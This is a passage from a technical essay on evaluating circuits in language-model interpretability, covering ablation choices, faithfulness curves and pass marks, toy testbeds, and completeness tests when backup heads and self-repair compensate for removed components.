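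The last column helps in judging the 13.2% to 24.4% range because the rates count differences of any size. A loss of one or two points corresponds to one or two prompts in 100. Some reversals this small are probably noise, and many of the rest would do little harm to someone choosing a circuit. The errors under zero ablation are harder to dismiss because more of them are large. Among the edited circuits for the four language-model tasks, 10,607 of 16,234 reversals under zero ablation involved a loss of at least five points, compared with 333 of 2,879 under resample ablation.

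Geng and colleagues measured Q under resample ablation too, which biases the comparison in favor of resample ablation. Part of the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% may therefore reflect disagreement between two kinds of ablation, and not an error in zero ablation alone. The paper acknowledges that a circuit can match the model's answers without using the model's mechanism, so its results concern behavior and do not establish which circuit is the true one.

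### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to what they call context distortion. Replacing signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components no longer compute what they do in the intact model. A circuit can score well because the replacement values happen to disrupt it little. The idea overlaps with spoofing, but the emphasis is on the components that remain.

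To test the explanation, they chose 100 misranked pairs from the search experiment in which the preferred circuit was at least half a point worse and the misranking appeared on both the validation and held-out prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the intact model's signals outside them. For each pair they tried ten random selections at each of five levels, from 80% down to 5% of the components that had been receiving replaced inputs. A selection counted only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

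This reversed the misranking in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that came from resample ablation. Restoring 80% is a weak test because it brings both circuits close to the intact model, but restoring only 5% was enough in 60 pairs. The typical successful selection at that level restored 17 connections into a single component. With up to 50 attempts per pair, some close rankings might have flipped by chance, although the check on held-out prompts makes this less likely. The experiment gives good evidence that a small part of the surroundings can determine which circuit scores higher. It doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may carry information that the circuit could never have computed.

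### Why spread computation should make distortion worse

Context distortion is probably greater when computation is spread out, though this is an inference that no one seems to have tested directly. Suppose a late component reads the sum of 1,000 earlier outputs that each carry an equal share of the useful signal. A circuit that keeps 500 of them preserves half the signal, and one that keeps 50 preserves a twentieth. The smaller circuit also replaces 950 outputs instead of 500. If each replacement adds an independent error of the same typical size, the total error grows with the square root of the number of replacements, so it is about 1.4 times larger in the smaller circuit. Because the useful signal is also ten times weaker, the ratio of signal to error is about 14 times lower.

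Errors that point the same way add up faster. This happens under zero ablation if later components rely on many small offsets that all disappear together. It also happens when all the replacements come from one other prompt, because 950 outputs then reflect the same wrong context and 50 conflict with them. In this example, the total error nearly doubles and the signal becomes 19 times weaker relative to that error.

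When a behavior is spread across many components, a small circuit replaces components that contributed much of it. The circuit's low score then reflects both the contributions it leaves out and damage to the contributions it keeps, and these two losses are hard to separate. A circuit for a concentrated behavior may also replace most of the model, but the few strong components it keeps still produce most of the behavior.

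*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides the closest evidence. Its method trains a small add-on to a model so that a behavior can run through fewer edges. Senthil Kumar found the circuits with resample ablation, then tested some of them with mean ablation. The results for the Python documentation task varied sharply.

| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy under mean ablation |
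|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 512 | 5.7% | 92% |

The circuit that survived kept the largest share of its model, but three circuits in three different models can't establish a trend. Senthil Kumar adds that circuits from unmodified models were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of edges was ablated, and that those that withstood other replacements generally kept most of the model. According to the paper, this is consistent with sensitivity rising as more edges are ablated.

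Li and Janson found a related pattern in the IOI task. The advantage of their own, gentler ablation over other kinds grew as circuits became smaller. Neither study varied how widely a behavior was spread. A direct test would use a single model and compare equally small circuits for a concentrated behavior and a widely spread one.

### Optimal ablation

The gentler method is called optimal ablation. Instead of zero or an average, it replaces each component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

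a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M with A set to a, M)

Here A is the component and L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the full model's. Li and Janson use KL divergence for L, so no circuit can score better than the full model.

Suppose a model chooses between two labels and relies entirely on one component. If that component's information is removed, the sensible output is 50% for each label. If the component instead takes its value from an input with the other label, the model is certain of the wrong label, and the KL divergence from its original output is infinite. The component is equally important in both cases, but the second measurement also includes the effect of the misleading value, called spoofing, which the method is meant to prevent.

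Replacing a component with the constant that gives the lowest loss never does more damage than replacing it with zero, its mean, or values drawn at random from other prompts. Random replacement gives the average loss over many constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest loss in it. Since a constant carries no information about the current prompt, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from the other methods to spoofing.

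In an experiment that ablated each of GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs separately on the IOI task, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation, and 17.7% of that under replacement from a random prompt. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under those three methods therefore came from the replacement value.

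They also searched for IOI circuits with each type of ablation. At 1,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under replacement from a random prompt. Replacement from a matched prompt, the usual form of resample ablation, came closest, but the loss under optimal ablation was still 32% lower.

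Human-built circuits also looked better under optimal ablation. The best circuit with the same number of edges as the published IOI circuit had only 29% less loss. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% less loss than the published one. Li and Janson argue that a good score should rate the published circuit highly because people chose it through careful study. This is reasonable but partly circular, because faithfulness scores are supposed to test whether such circuits are right.

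Optimal ablation has several limits:

- It reduces spoofing without eliminating it. If a component always conveys something specific, there may be no neutral value to substitute.
- The fitted constants may awaken mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson think this unlikely for complex tasks, since dormant duplicates would waste capacity, but the backup heads in the IOI circuit show that models do contain spare mechanisms.
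- The best constants depend on the circuit, so each candidate needs its own optimization. This makes the method impractical as the scoring rule inside ACDC or EAP, which must compare many candidates.

When a behavior is spread across many mechanisms, a small circuit leaves hundreds or thousands of components to replace, each with its own fitted constant. If most prompts share the same answer, these constants could supply it themselves. Varying the answers helps prevent this, because no constant can identify the right name when the names change from prompt to prompt. It also helps to fit constants for random circuits of the same size and compare their scores with the original circuit's.

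### Matching the ablation to the claim

Some of the six choices follow from how the researcher describes the circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit is defined as a set of edges, and testing at specific token positions if the circuit specifies them. They also confirmed on compiled toy models that the search method and the final test should use the same ablation.

The right replacement value depends on which part of the behavior needs explaining. In the IOI task, zero ablation also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to explain how the model chooses between names. The choice of prompts to average over therefore matters as much as the decision to use a mean. Resample ablation with matched prompts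 is suited to finding what changes the answer, but each replacement prompt pushes the model toward a particular alternative. Averaging scores over several replacement prompts reduces the influence of any one of them.

For a spread behavior, I would not expect any single replacement value to give a trustworthy score for a small circuit.

Researchers can choose one ablation method in advance for the main test and then repeat the test with another, as Li and Subramani did when they reran their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. Optimal ablation is especially useful as the second method. If a circuit scores 20% under mean ablation and 70% under optimal ablation, and random circuits of the same size score low under both, the replacement values probably caused much of the shortfall. If the circuit stays near 20% under both, the shortfall more likely comes from missing components.

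## Circuit size, and why pass marks from toy models mislead

A faithfulness score describes a circuit of one particular size. If 500 edges recover 40% of a behavior, 1,000 edges might recover 45% or 95%, depending on how the behavior is spread. The faithfulness curve shows this by plotting faithfulness against circuit size. Researchers often choose a pass mark instead, such as 85%, and report only the size of the smallest circuit that reaches it. The choice of mark hardly matters for a concentrated behavior, but for a spread one it can change the reported size sixteenfold and reverse the result of a comparison.

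### Measuring a faithfulness curve

Usually, a search method scores every edge's importance once, on a set of training prompts. The researcher keeps the top-scoring 0.1% of edges, ablates the rest, and measures faithfulness on separate prompts, then repeats this with larger shares using the same scores. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues use ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model.

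Edges can be ranked by their signed scores or by absolute values. Signed scores put the most helpful edges first and the counterweights last, so the curve may rise above 1 and fall only near the end. Absolute values add strong counterweights early, which tends to keep larger circuits closer to the full model's behavior, but very small circuits can score below 0. The top-ranked edges may also fail to form a path from input to output. Researchers can avoid this by building the circuit backward from the output, adding at each step the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far.

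Size needs a unit as well. Mueller and colleagues count edges, and they count a whole component as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only some of the numbers in a component's output vector, each of its edges counts in proportion:

size = sum over kept edges of (numbers kept in the sender's output / all numbers in it)

They then divide the edge count by the number of possible edges. This puts different kinds of circuit on one scale, but it penalizes circuits made of whole components. Keeping one early attention head adds hundreds of edges to the count, even if only a few of them matter.

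A curve also depends on the ranking used to produce it. Another ranking might reach the same faithfulness with fewer edges, so the size at which a curve first reaches 85% is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest circuit that reaches 85%.

### Two areas: CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare search methods without choosing a circuit size, so they summarize the whole curve. Write f(k) for the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model. The two summaries are

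CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best, so overshooting counts as an error. CPR suits a search for helpful components, and CMD suits a search for everything that matters. In practice the benchmark joins the ten measured points with straight lines and adds up the areas.

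The table applies both to three invented models with 1,000 components each. In the concentrated model, ten components contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. The other two models are the unequal case from earlier, where contributions are proportional to 1/rank, and the equal case.

| Model | f at 0.1% | f at 1% | f at 5% | f at 20% | f at 50% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
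| Concentrated | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Unequal parts | 13% | 39% | 60% | 79% | 91% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Equal parts | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The search is perfect in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the models. A CMD of 0.14 on a real model could come from a perfect search on a behavior spread across many mechanisms or a mediocre search on a concentrated one.

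As long as a curve stays at or below 100%, CPR and CMD add up to 1 and carry the same information. Counterweights can push the curve above 100%, and then the sum exceeds 1. In the earlier counterweight model, with components ranked from most helpful to most harmful, the curve reaches 100% at half of the components, 150% at three quarters, and 100% again for the full model. The exact areas are a CPR of 0.875 and a CMD of 0.375. But MIB has no measurement points between 50% and 100% of the model, where the overshoot occurs. The score is 100% at both of those sizes, so the MIB calculation would give a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25.

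### How search methods score

Random circuits in MIB have a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75. A CPR of 0.25 amounts to no faithfulness at all, even with half of the edges in place, and is mostly a product of the ten circuit sizes used. If a method's circuits score 0 at every size up to half of the model, the straight line from there to the full model's score of 1 still encloses a triangle with an area of 0.25.

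The equal-parts arithmetic applies less well to edges, because edges work in chains. A random half of 1,000 equal, additive components would score 50%, but a random half of the edges probably leaves few long chains unbroken.

The table gives CMD scores from the benchmark's 2025 baselines, all with resample ablation. Two of the tasks are multiple-choice: color questions whose answer is in the prompt, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset. EAP-IG appears in two versions, one interpolating the model's inputs and the other its internal activations. The last row shows the activation version applied to single numbers in the components' outputs instead of to edges.

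| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Colors, Llama 3.1 8B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Node version of EAP-IG | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

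Edge-based methods score close to 0 on IOI and do worse on science questions. This could be because answering science questions involves more of the model, because gradient estimates are less accurate there, or both. The choice of method accounts for a good deal of the score, since methods differ by as much as 0.18 versus 0.37 on the same task. Mueller and colleagues attribute the poor scores in the last row to how size is counted, since each node adds many edges.

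A CMD near 0 is weaker evidence of a small circuit than it looks, because circuits of up to 5% of the model occupy only 5% of the horizontal axis. If a method's circuits for GPT-2 small scored 0 at every size up to 2% of the edges (about 650 edges) and 100% from 5% upward, its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's. These areas were intended for comparing methods, and the benchmark paper describes its treatment of size as useful mainly for relative comparisons. Finding out whether a behavior has a circuit small enough to read requires looking at the left end of the curve, where the circuits are smallest.

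Another problem with CPR is that it has no upper limit. On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG (inputs) has a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits, averaged over all sizes, have more than three times the model's normalized logit difference. Its CMD on the same task is 0.04. The two figures are compatible because the benchmark uses different circuits for each, ranking edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

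### One comparison, several winners

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of what a pass mark can do. Elimadi tested whether adversarial training makes a model's circuits smaller. Adversarial training nudges the model's input vectors in the direction that hurts its predictions most and teaches it to predict well anyway. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small on a billion tokens of text, once in the standard way and once with half of the training objective computed on inputs nudged like this. Both models still got more than 99% of IOI prompts right. Elimadi then ranked each model's 32,491 edges with EAP-IG and measured faithfulness on 200 prompts, using name-swapped prompts for the resample ablation.

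| Edges kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 32,491 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Which model has the smaller circuit depends on the rule. The next table applies several rules to these same two curves.

| Rule | Standard model | Robust model | Favors |
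|---|---|---|---|
| First size to reach 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges | standard |
| First size to reach 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | neither |
| First size to reach 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | neither |
| First size to reach 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | robust |
| First size to reach 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | robust |
| Size from which it stays above 95% | 16,000 | 8,000 | robust |
| First size between 99% and 101% | 32,491 (everything) | 16,000 | robust |
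| Area under the curve, logarithmic size axis | 0.87 | 0.60 | standard |
| Area under the curve, linear size axis (as in CPR) | 0.94 | 0.96 | robust |

Elimadi reports the results at the five marks from 70% to 95% and the area on a logarithmic axis. The other three rows follow from the published curve. Comparing the models at a fixed circuit size of 5% of the edges, about 1,600, would also favor the robust model, since it scores 0.91 and 0.97 at the neighboring sizes, against 0.87 and 0.89 for the other model.

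Some of these gaps are less certain than they look. At 2,000 edges the standard model misses the 90% mark by only 0.01. With slightly different prompts it might have passed, and the gap at 90% would have been twofold instead of fourfold. The eightfold gap at 95% depends on a temporary rise in the robust model's score, which reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges and falls back to 0.92 at 4,000. If a circuit must stay above the mark as it grows, the gap is twofold. The sizes tested are also far apart, so a model that first passes at 4,000 edges could have crossed the mark anywhere between 2,000 and 4,000. The true ratio at 90% therefore lies between about 2 and 8.

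The direction of the result at high pass marks seems reliable within this setup. All four robust models that passed Elimadi's checks needed 1,000 to 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. A second pair, trained on different text, gave 1,000 against 4,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 against 8,000 at 95%. The standard model's lead at 70% is less reliable, since it disappears for one of those four robust models and reverses in the second pair. Each curve comes from a single run on a fixed set of prompts, without error bars.

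The two areas conflict because each axis gives more weight to different circuit sizes. Circuits of 128 edges or fewer take up 47% of the logarithmic axis, although almost all of them score below 0 and nobody would propose them as explanations. Circuits of more than 16,000 edges, each containing half of the model, take up 51% of the linear axis. How the circuits are built matters more than which model is used. When Elimadi rebuilt the IOI circuits so that their edges always connected, the logarithmic area rose by 0.81, three times the gap between the standard and robust models.

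The same study contains a real example of a steep curve and a slow one. On the Greater-Than task (choosing a later year), the standard model's circuit reaches 0.88 with 128 edges, while its IOI circuit reaches 0.13 at that size. The Greater-Than circuit then stays between 0.87 and 0.94 until it first reaches 95% at 8,000 edges. Its first 88% is concentrated in a few edges and the rest is spread across many, but reporting the circuit's size at a single pass mark would show only one of these facts.

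### Where the marks come from

Few papers explain their choice of pass mark. Elimadi requires a set of edges to reproduce at least 85% of the behavior to count as a circuit, but doesn't argue for 85% over 80% or 90%. Reporting several pass marks makes up for much of this. The study does justify its separate requirement that each robust model keep 85% accuracy on IOI. That threshold allows for ordinary drift during training and is far above the 55.4% accuracy of a model that never learned the task.

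*Sparse Transformer* adds neurons until the circuit gives the right token at least 0.95 of its original probability. It also records when removing the circuit cuts that probability to 0.2 or less, but it doesn't justify either threshold.

Another approach is to set a minimum effect for each component and accept whatever faithfulness results. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, kept every feature with an estimated effect above 0.1 in a small model and 0.12 in a larger one. They raised the cutoff for the larger model so that the circuit would fit on a page and people could label all its features. This is a fair reason, since a circuit explains little if nobody can read it, but it makes the cutoff depend on how much time researchers have for labeling as much as on the model.

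Requiring a score within a band such as 99% to 101% would rule out overshooting, which a minimum score does not. But when the computation is spread out, a circuit needs almost the whole model to score within that band. Fixing the share of edges instead gives every behavior a circuit of the same size, so behaviors can be compared only by their scores.

Toy models mislead indirectly by making it seem normal for a correct circuit to score close to 100%, although none of these papers takes its number from a toy model.

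### Models with known circuits

Researchers test circuit search methods on artificial models because they know the correct circuit in advance. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, without training. The components that the program doesn't need are idle, so a correct circuit performs as well as the full model when all other components are removed.

Even in toy models, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues examined a compiled two-layer model that outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are an "x". The edge from the input to the second layer's attention head carries only one piece of information that the model uses, each token's position. Because positions are the same in every prompt, resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy and the edge looks irrelevant, whereas zero ablation destroys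 the information and the edge looks essential.

An earlier study included the edge in its answer key, as zero ablation requires, but ran its search methods with resample ablation, so the methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly, and they did the same on a second compiled program. If a model with a handful of edges has two "true" circuits, depending on the ablation, then a pass mark on a language model must also depend on the ablation.

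InterpBench is a collection of small models trained, rather than compiled, to carry out known computations. Geng and colleagues used ten of them in their study of misranking and found that the known circuits gave the same answers as the full models on 97.33% to 100% of held-out prompts. These figures measure agreement between answers, which can be perfect even when most of the margin is gone, so they don't show that a real circuit should score at least 97%. The published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small scores 99.00% on the same measure, although it recovered only 87% of the logit difference in its original test, which used a different ablation.

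Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this type with six layers, four heads per layer and a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Because they knew the true edges, they could check how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Ranking of true edges, InterpBench-style model | CMD on IOI, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
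| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Testing each edge exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Testing every edge exactly, by patching it and measuring the result, gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small but did worse than chance on the toy model with the known circuit. For this method, performance on the toy model did not predict performance on the language model. The benchmark ran this slow method on fewer examples, which may explain part of the failure. The method also tests edges one at a time, so it can miss those that matter only in combination.

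### Models trained to be sparse

Some newer testbeds are models trained on ordinary text, but with an architecture that favors small circuits. The model in *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 MLP neurons, of which only the eight most active can fire on any token. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) restrict the connections between units instead of their activity, and also yield compact circuits.

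In the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the story model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Zeroing all but eleven of the MLP neurons preserves 0.95 of that probability, while zeroing only those eleven cuts it to 0.2 of its original value. Zeroing eleven random neurons changes almost nothing. Of 16 prompts, 15 reached the 0.95 mark within 50 neurons, with a median of 12.

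These scores are ratios of probabilities, which compress large differences. The eleven neurons lower the probability of "eat" from about 98.3% to 94.0%, so the circuit passes at 0.95. But the odds fall from about 58 to 1 to about 16 to 1. On the log-odds scale, which is closer to a logit difference, the circuit keeps only 68% and would fail an 85% mark.

The mark is also a poor guide to what happens when the circuit is removed. Of the 15 circuits that passed, five left more than a third of the probability in place when zeroed. In the most extreme case, a prompt that ends in "mirror", three neurons score 0.96, yet zeroing them leaves 0.905 of the probability. *Sparse Transformer* attributes such cases to redundant pathways. Part of the effect again comes from the scale, because the model starts out so confident. Its odds on "mirror" are roughly 1,000 to 1, the three neurons alone give 24 to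 1, and the model without them gives about 9 to 1. So these neurons matter a good deal, but they supply less than half of the log-odds, which a reader couldn't tell from the 0.96 score.

Another experiment with the same model suggests how such a circuit might look in an ordinary model. A dense MLP with an eighth as many neurons learned to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each sparse neuron, while each dense neuron drew on about 150 sparse ones. If every layer behaved this way, a circuit of 12 sparse neurons would involve up to 240 dense neurons, nearly all of which would also serve many other functions. A test that allowed only 12 neurons would fail this larger circuit, even though it would perform the same computation. This is a rough estimate, since the experiment covered a single layer and measured which neurons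 are active together, not what happens when they are ablated.

### Garden-path sentences

Hanna and Mueller's December 2024 study of garden-path sentences shows how far a useful circuit in an ordinary language model can be from such marks. Readers first interpret these sentences one way and then have to reinterpret them. "The guitarist knew the song" can end there, or it can continue with "was too long", which makes the song a subject instead of an object. Similarly, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma or with "was", depending on the reading.

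They searched a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and a Gemma 2 model with two billion for the features that determine the choice between the continuations. In both models they left the earliest layers intact, because those mainly detect individual words.

| Model | Sentence type | Features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
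| Gemma 2 | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

The smallest circuit has by far the highest score, and it would have been the only one of the four to pass if the sole requirement were a score of at least 85%. Hanna and Mueller took its score of 3.48 as a sign that it lacked many features that push toward the other reading. Averaging per-sentence ratios may also have inflated the score, since with only 24 sentences of each type, one or two small denominators could have a large effect.

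As the researchers lowered the cutoff and the circuits grew, faithfulness moved toward 1 slowly and unevenly. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma 2. They judged that too many to label by hand, and the automatic labeling methods they tried were poor at recognizing grammatical features.

So they stopped at the partial circuits and tested those differently. Some of the features detect subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Switching Pythia's subject detectors on and its object detectors off, and adjusting the clause detectors to match, reversed its preferred reading of "signed the bill" sentences. The opposite change reversed its preferred reading of "knew the song" sentences. Changing the same number of random features had no such effect, and the reversals were replicated on nearly 16,000 further sentences. The switched-on features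 had an activation of 2.0, while the average activations on ambiguous sentences were 0.27 to 0.41, so the experiment is better evidence that these features can control the reading than that they normally determine it.

### Two ways to go wrong

One error in applying a high pass mark to a spread behavior is to reject incomplete but informative circuits, as a reader would by dismissing the garden-path circuits for scoring below 85%. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.20 can't be the whole mechanism, as Hanna and Mueller said, but it still identified grammatical features that change the model's output in the predicted direction. Showing that such features influence the model's choice requires evidence from interventions with random controls. A faithfulness near 1 is necessary only for claiming that a circuit is how the model does the task.

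The other error is to keep adding components until the score passes and then call the result a circuit. Elimadi's standard model passes 95% with 16,000 edges, which is 49% of its graph. The first 1,000 edges bring faithfulness to 0.87, and the next 15,000 add 0.11, or less than 0.01 per thousand. A good check for this padding is to start from the 1,000-edge core and add different random batches of the circuit's remaining edges. If every batch raises the score by about the same small amount, the ranking no longer separates important edges from unimportant ones. This check is better than comparing the large circuit with a random one of the same size, which would not reveal the padding because random circuits with half of a model's edges score close to 0 in MIB.

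For that model, "a 16,000-edge circuit with 98% faithfulness" is accurate but suggests a mechanism that nobody has found. It is more informative to report that 1,000 edges recover 87% of the behavior and that the remaining 13 points are spread over some of the other 31,000.

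## Testing completeness when other components compensate

A faithfulness curve measures how much of a behavior a circuit can produce by itself. It doesn't show whether the rest of the model could produce the same behavior, or whether some components behave differently once others are removed. Subset completeness is meant to detect both, but the results are hard to interpret because the ablation itself causes some of the changes.

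### Choosing what to remove

The test removes the same set K of components from the circuit and the full model. If their scores then separate, something outside the circuit is helping or hindering the damaged model. Nobody can try every K, so for the IOI circuit Wang and colleagues chose subsets in three ways:

- Random: ten subsets, with every subset equally likely.
- By class: all the heads with one role, such as every name mover.
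- Greedy: starting from nothing, draw ten heads at random, add the one whose removal changes the circuit's score most, and repeat. After ten runs, keep the sets with the largest gaps.

The random and class subsets produced only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. The greedy search then found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference.

Wang and colleagues list four greedy sets, which they found hard to interpret. Each contains four to seven heads from several classes, including at least one "previous token" head and at least one "induction" head. These two kinds of head perform consecutive steps in one of the circuit's two routes for detecting a repeated name, so the model may have another route that the circuit lacks.

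Random sampling may have missed such sets because they are small. When every subset is equally likely, a typical one contains about half of the circuit, and only 1.4% contain seven heads or fewer. Removing 13 of 26 heads probably breaks both the circuit and the model, so their scores would be similar even if the circuit were incomplete. The problem is worse in larger circuits. In a circuit of 300 components, nearly every random subset has between 120 and 180 members. A tester can avoid this by choosing a size, say 5, 20 or 50 components, and drawing random subsets of that size.

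Greedy search, by contrast, can overestimate the gap. It keeps the largest gap it finds, and part of that gap may be noise, especially if each component contributes only a few hundredths of a logit. Measuring the selected subsets again on new prompts would remove most of this bias.

### The IOI backups

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated all three at once. This should have severely impaired the model, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured each head's direct effect on the output again, several heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors.

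They kept eight of these, using an admittedly arbitrary cutoff of a 2% effect. Four behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two attended mainly to the repeated name. The two heads that push against the right answer both pushed less, and one of them, head 10.7, began to support it.

Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups or the two opposing heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. But it was much easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete, because random and class subsets were enough to expose large gaps. The two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

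So the simpler circuit better matches the intact model's output, while the larger one better predicts what happens when parts of the model fail. Whether the backups belong in the explanation depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the intact model's output or the effects of these failures, and subset completeness assumes the latter.

### Self-repair

Backup heads are one form of self-repair, in which later components respond to an ablation in ways that hide part of its effect. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual sentences. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, and late MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the model's preferred token lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes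 restored about 70% of the lost logits. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it, so dropout can't be the general cause.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The paper found self-repair in the later layers of several model families. It was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the direct contribution lost through ablation.

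Rushing and Nanda identified two causes of this compensation. The first is the normalization step before the output, which divides the running sum by its size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the sum, so the division enlarges everything that remains. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The second is neurons that partly cancel earlier components. If a component adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the component lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Because the results were so noisy, they thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain the compensation.

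Rushing and Nanda also argued that circuit discovery can tolerate some self-repair. It only has to sort components into important and unimportant, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that shrinking their measured effects doesn't change the list. This is much less reassuring when computation is spread out. If hundreds of components have effects near the cutoff, self-repair that hides 30% of each effect could drop many of them from the circuit. They do warn about borderline components, but most of a behavior's components are borderline when it is spread widely enough.

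### How backups and counterweights change the scores

Two invented models show how compensation distorts the tests. Both have a logit difference of 4 when intact. In both, the main component writes 3 logits toward the right answer, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 1.

In the first case, a backup adds nothing while the main component is present and adds 2 logits once it is removed. Other components add 1 logit. In the second case, a counterweight subtracts 2 logits while the main component is present and nothing once it is removed. Other components add 3 logits. The circuit under test leaves out only the backup in the first case and only the counterweight in the second.

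| Measurement | Backup model | Counterweight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing the main component | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of removing the backup or counterweight | 0 | −2 (the score rises) |
| The same cost after removing the main component | 2 | 0 |
| Faithfulness of the circuit | 100% | 150% |
| Removal completeness (ideal 0) | 50% | 0% |
| Gap between circuit and model, nothing removed | 0 | 2 |
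| Gap after removing the main component from both | 2 | 0 |

Single ablations understate the main component's contribution by two thirds in both models. They also make the backup look irrelevant and the counterweight look harmful. Removal completeness detects the missing backup, with an OR gate as the extreme case because compensation is full, but it gives a perfect score to the circuit that lacks the counterweight. Under subset completeness, removing the main component creates a gap between the circuit and the full model in the first case and eliminates it in the second. A tester who reports only the gap after removal would miss the counterweight.

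A small circuit for a spread behavior has a large gap from the start. In the earlier equal-parts model, it stays the same whichever subset the tester removes. The size of the gap is then uninformative, and the question is whether it changes. Gong and colleagues measure this by comparing how much each side loses:

|[F(M) − F(M without K)] − [F(C) − F(C without K)]|

This value is 0 for the equal-parts model, however small the circuit, and 2 for both models in the table. It separates compensation from the shortfall of a circuit that is too small, so it is the better version of the test for spread behaviors. It doesn't show whether a backup or a counterweight is responsible.

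### Scoring heads again after the main ones are gone

A perfectly dormant backup can't be told apart from an irrelevant component by measuring each one in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove this by constructing a pair with the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect of zero, of which only one takes over when the main components fail. Their remedy, conditional co-ablation, measures every candidate twice. For a set S of main components and a candidate u,

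score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S in place

The method measures the size of an effect by how far ablating u shifts the model's output distribution, so it doesn't require the right answer. It takes two runs of the model per candidate and no gradients.

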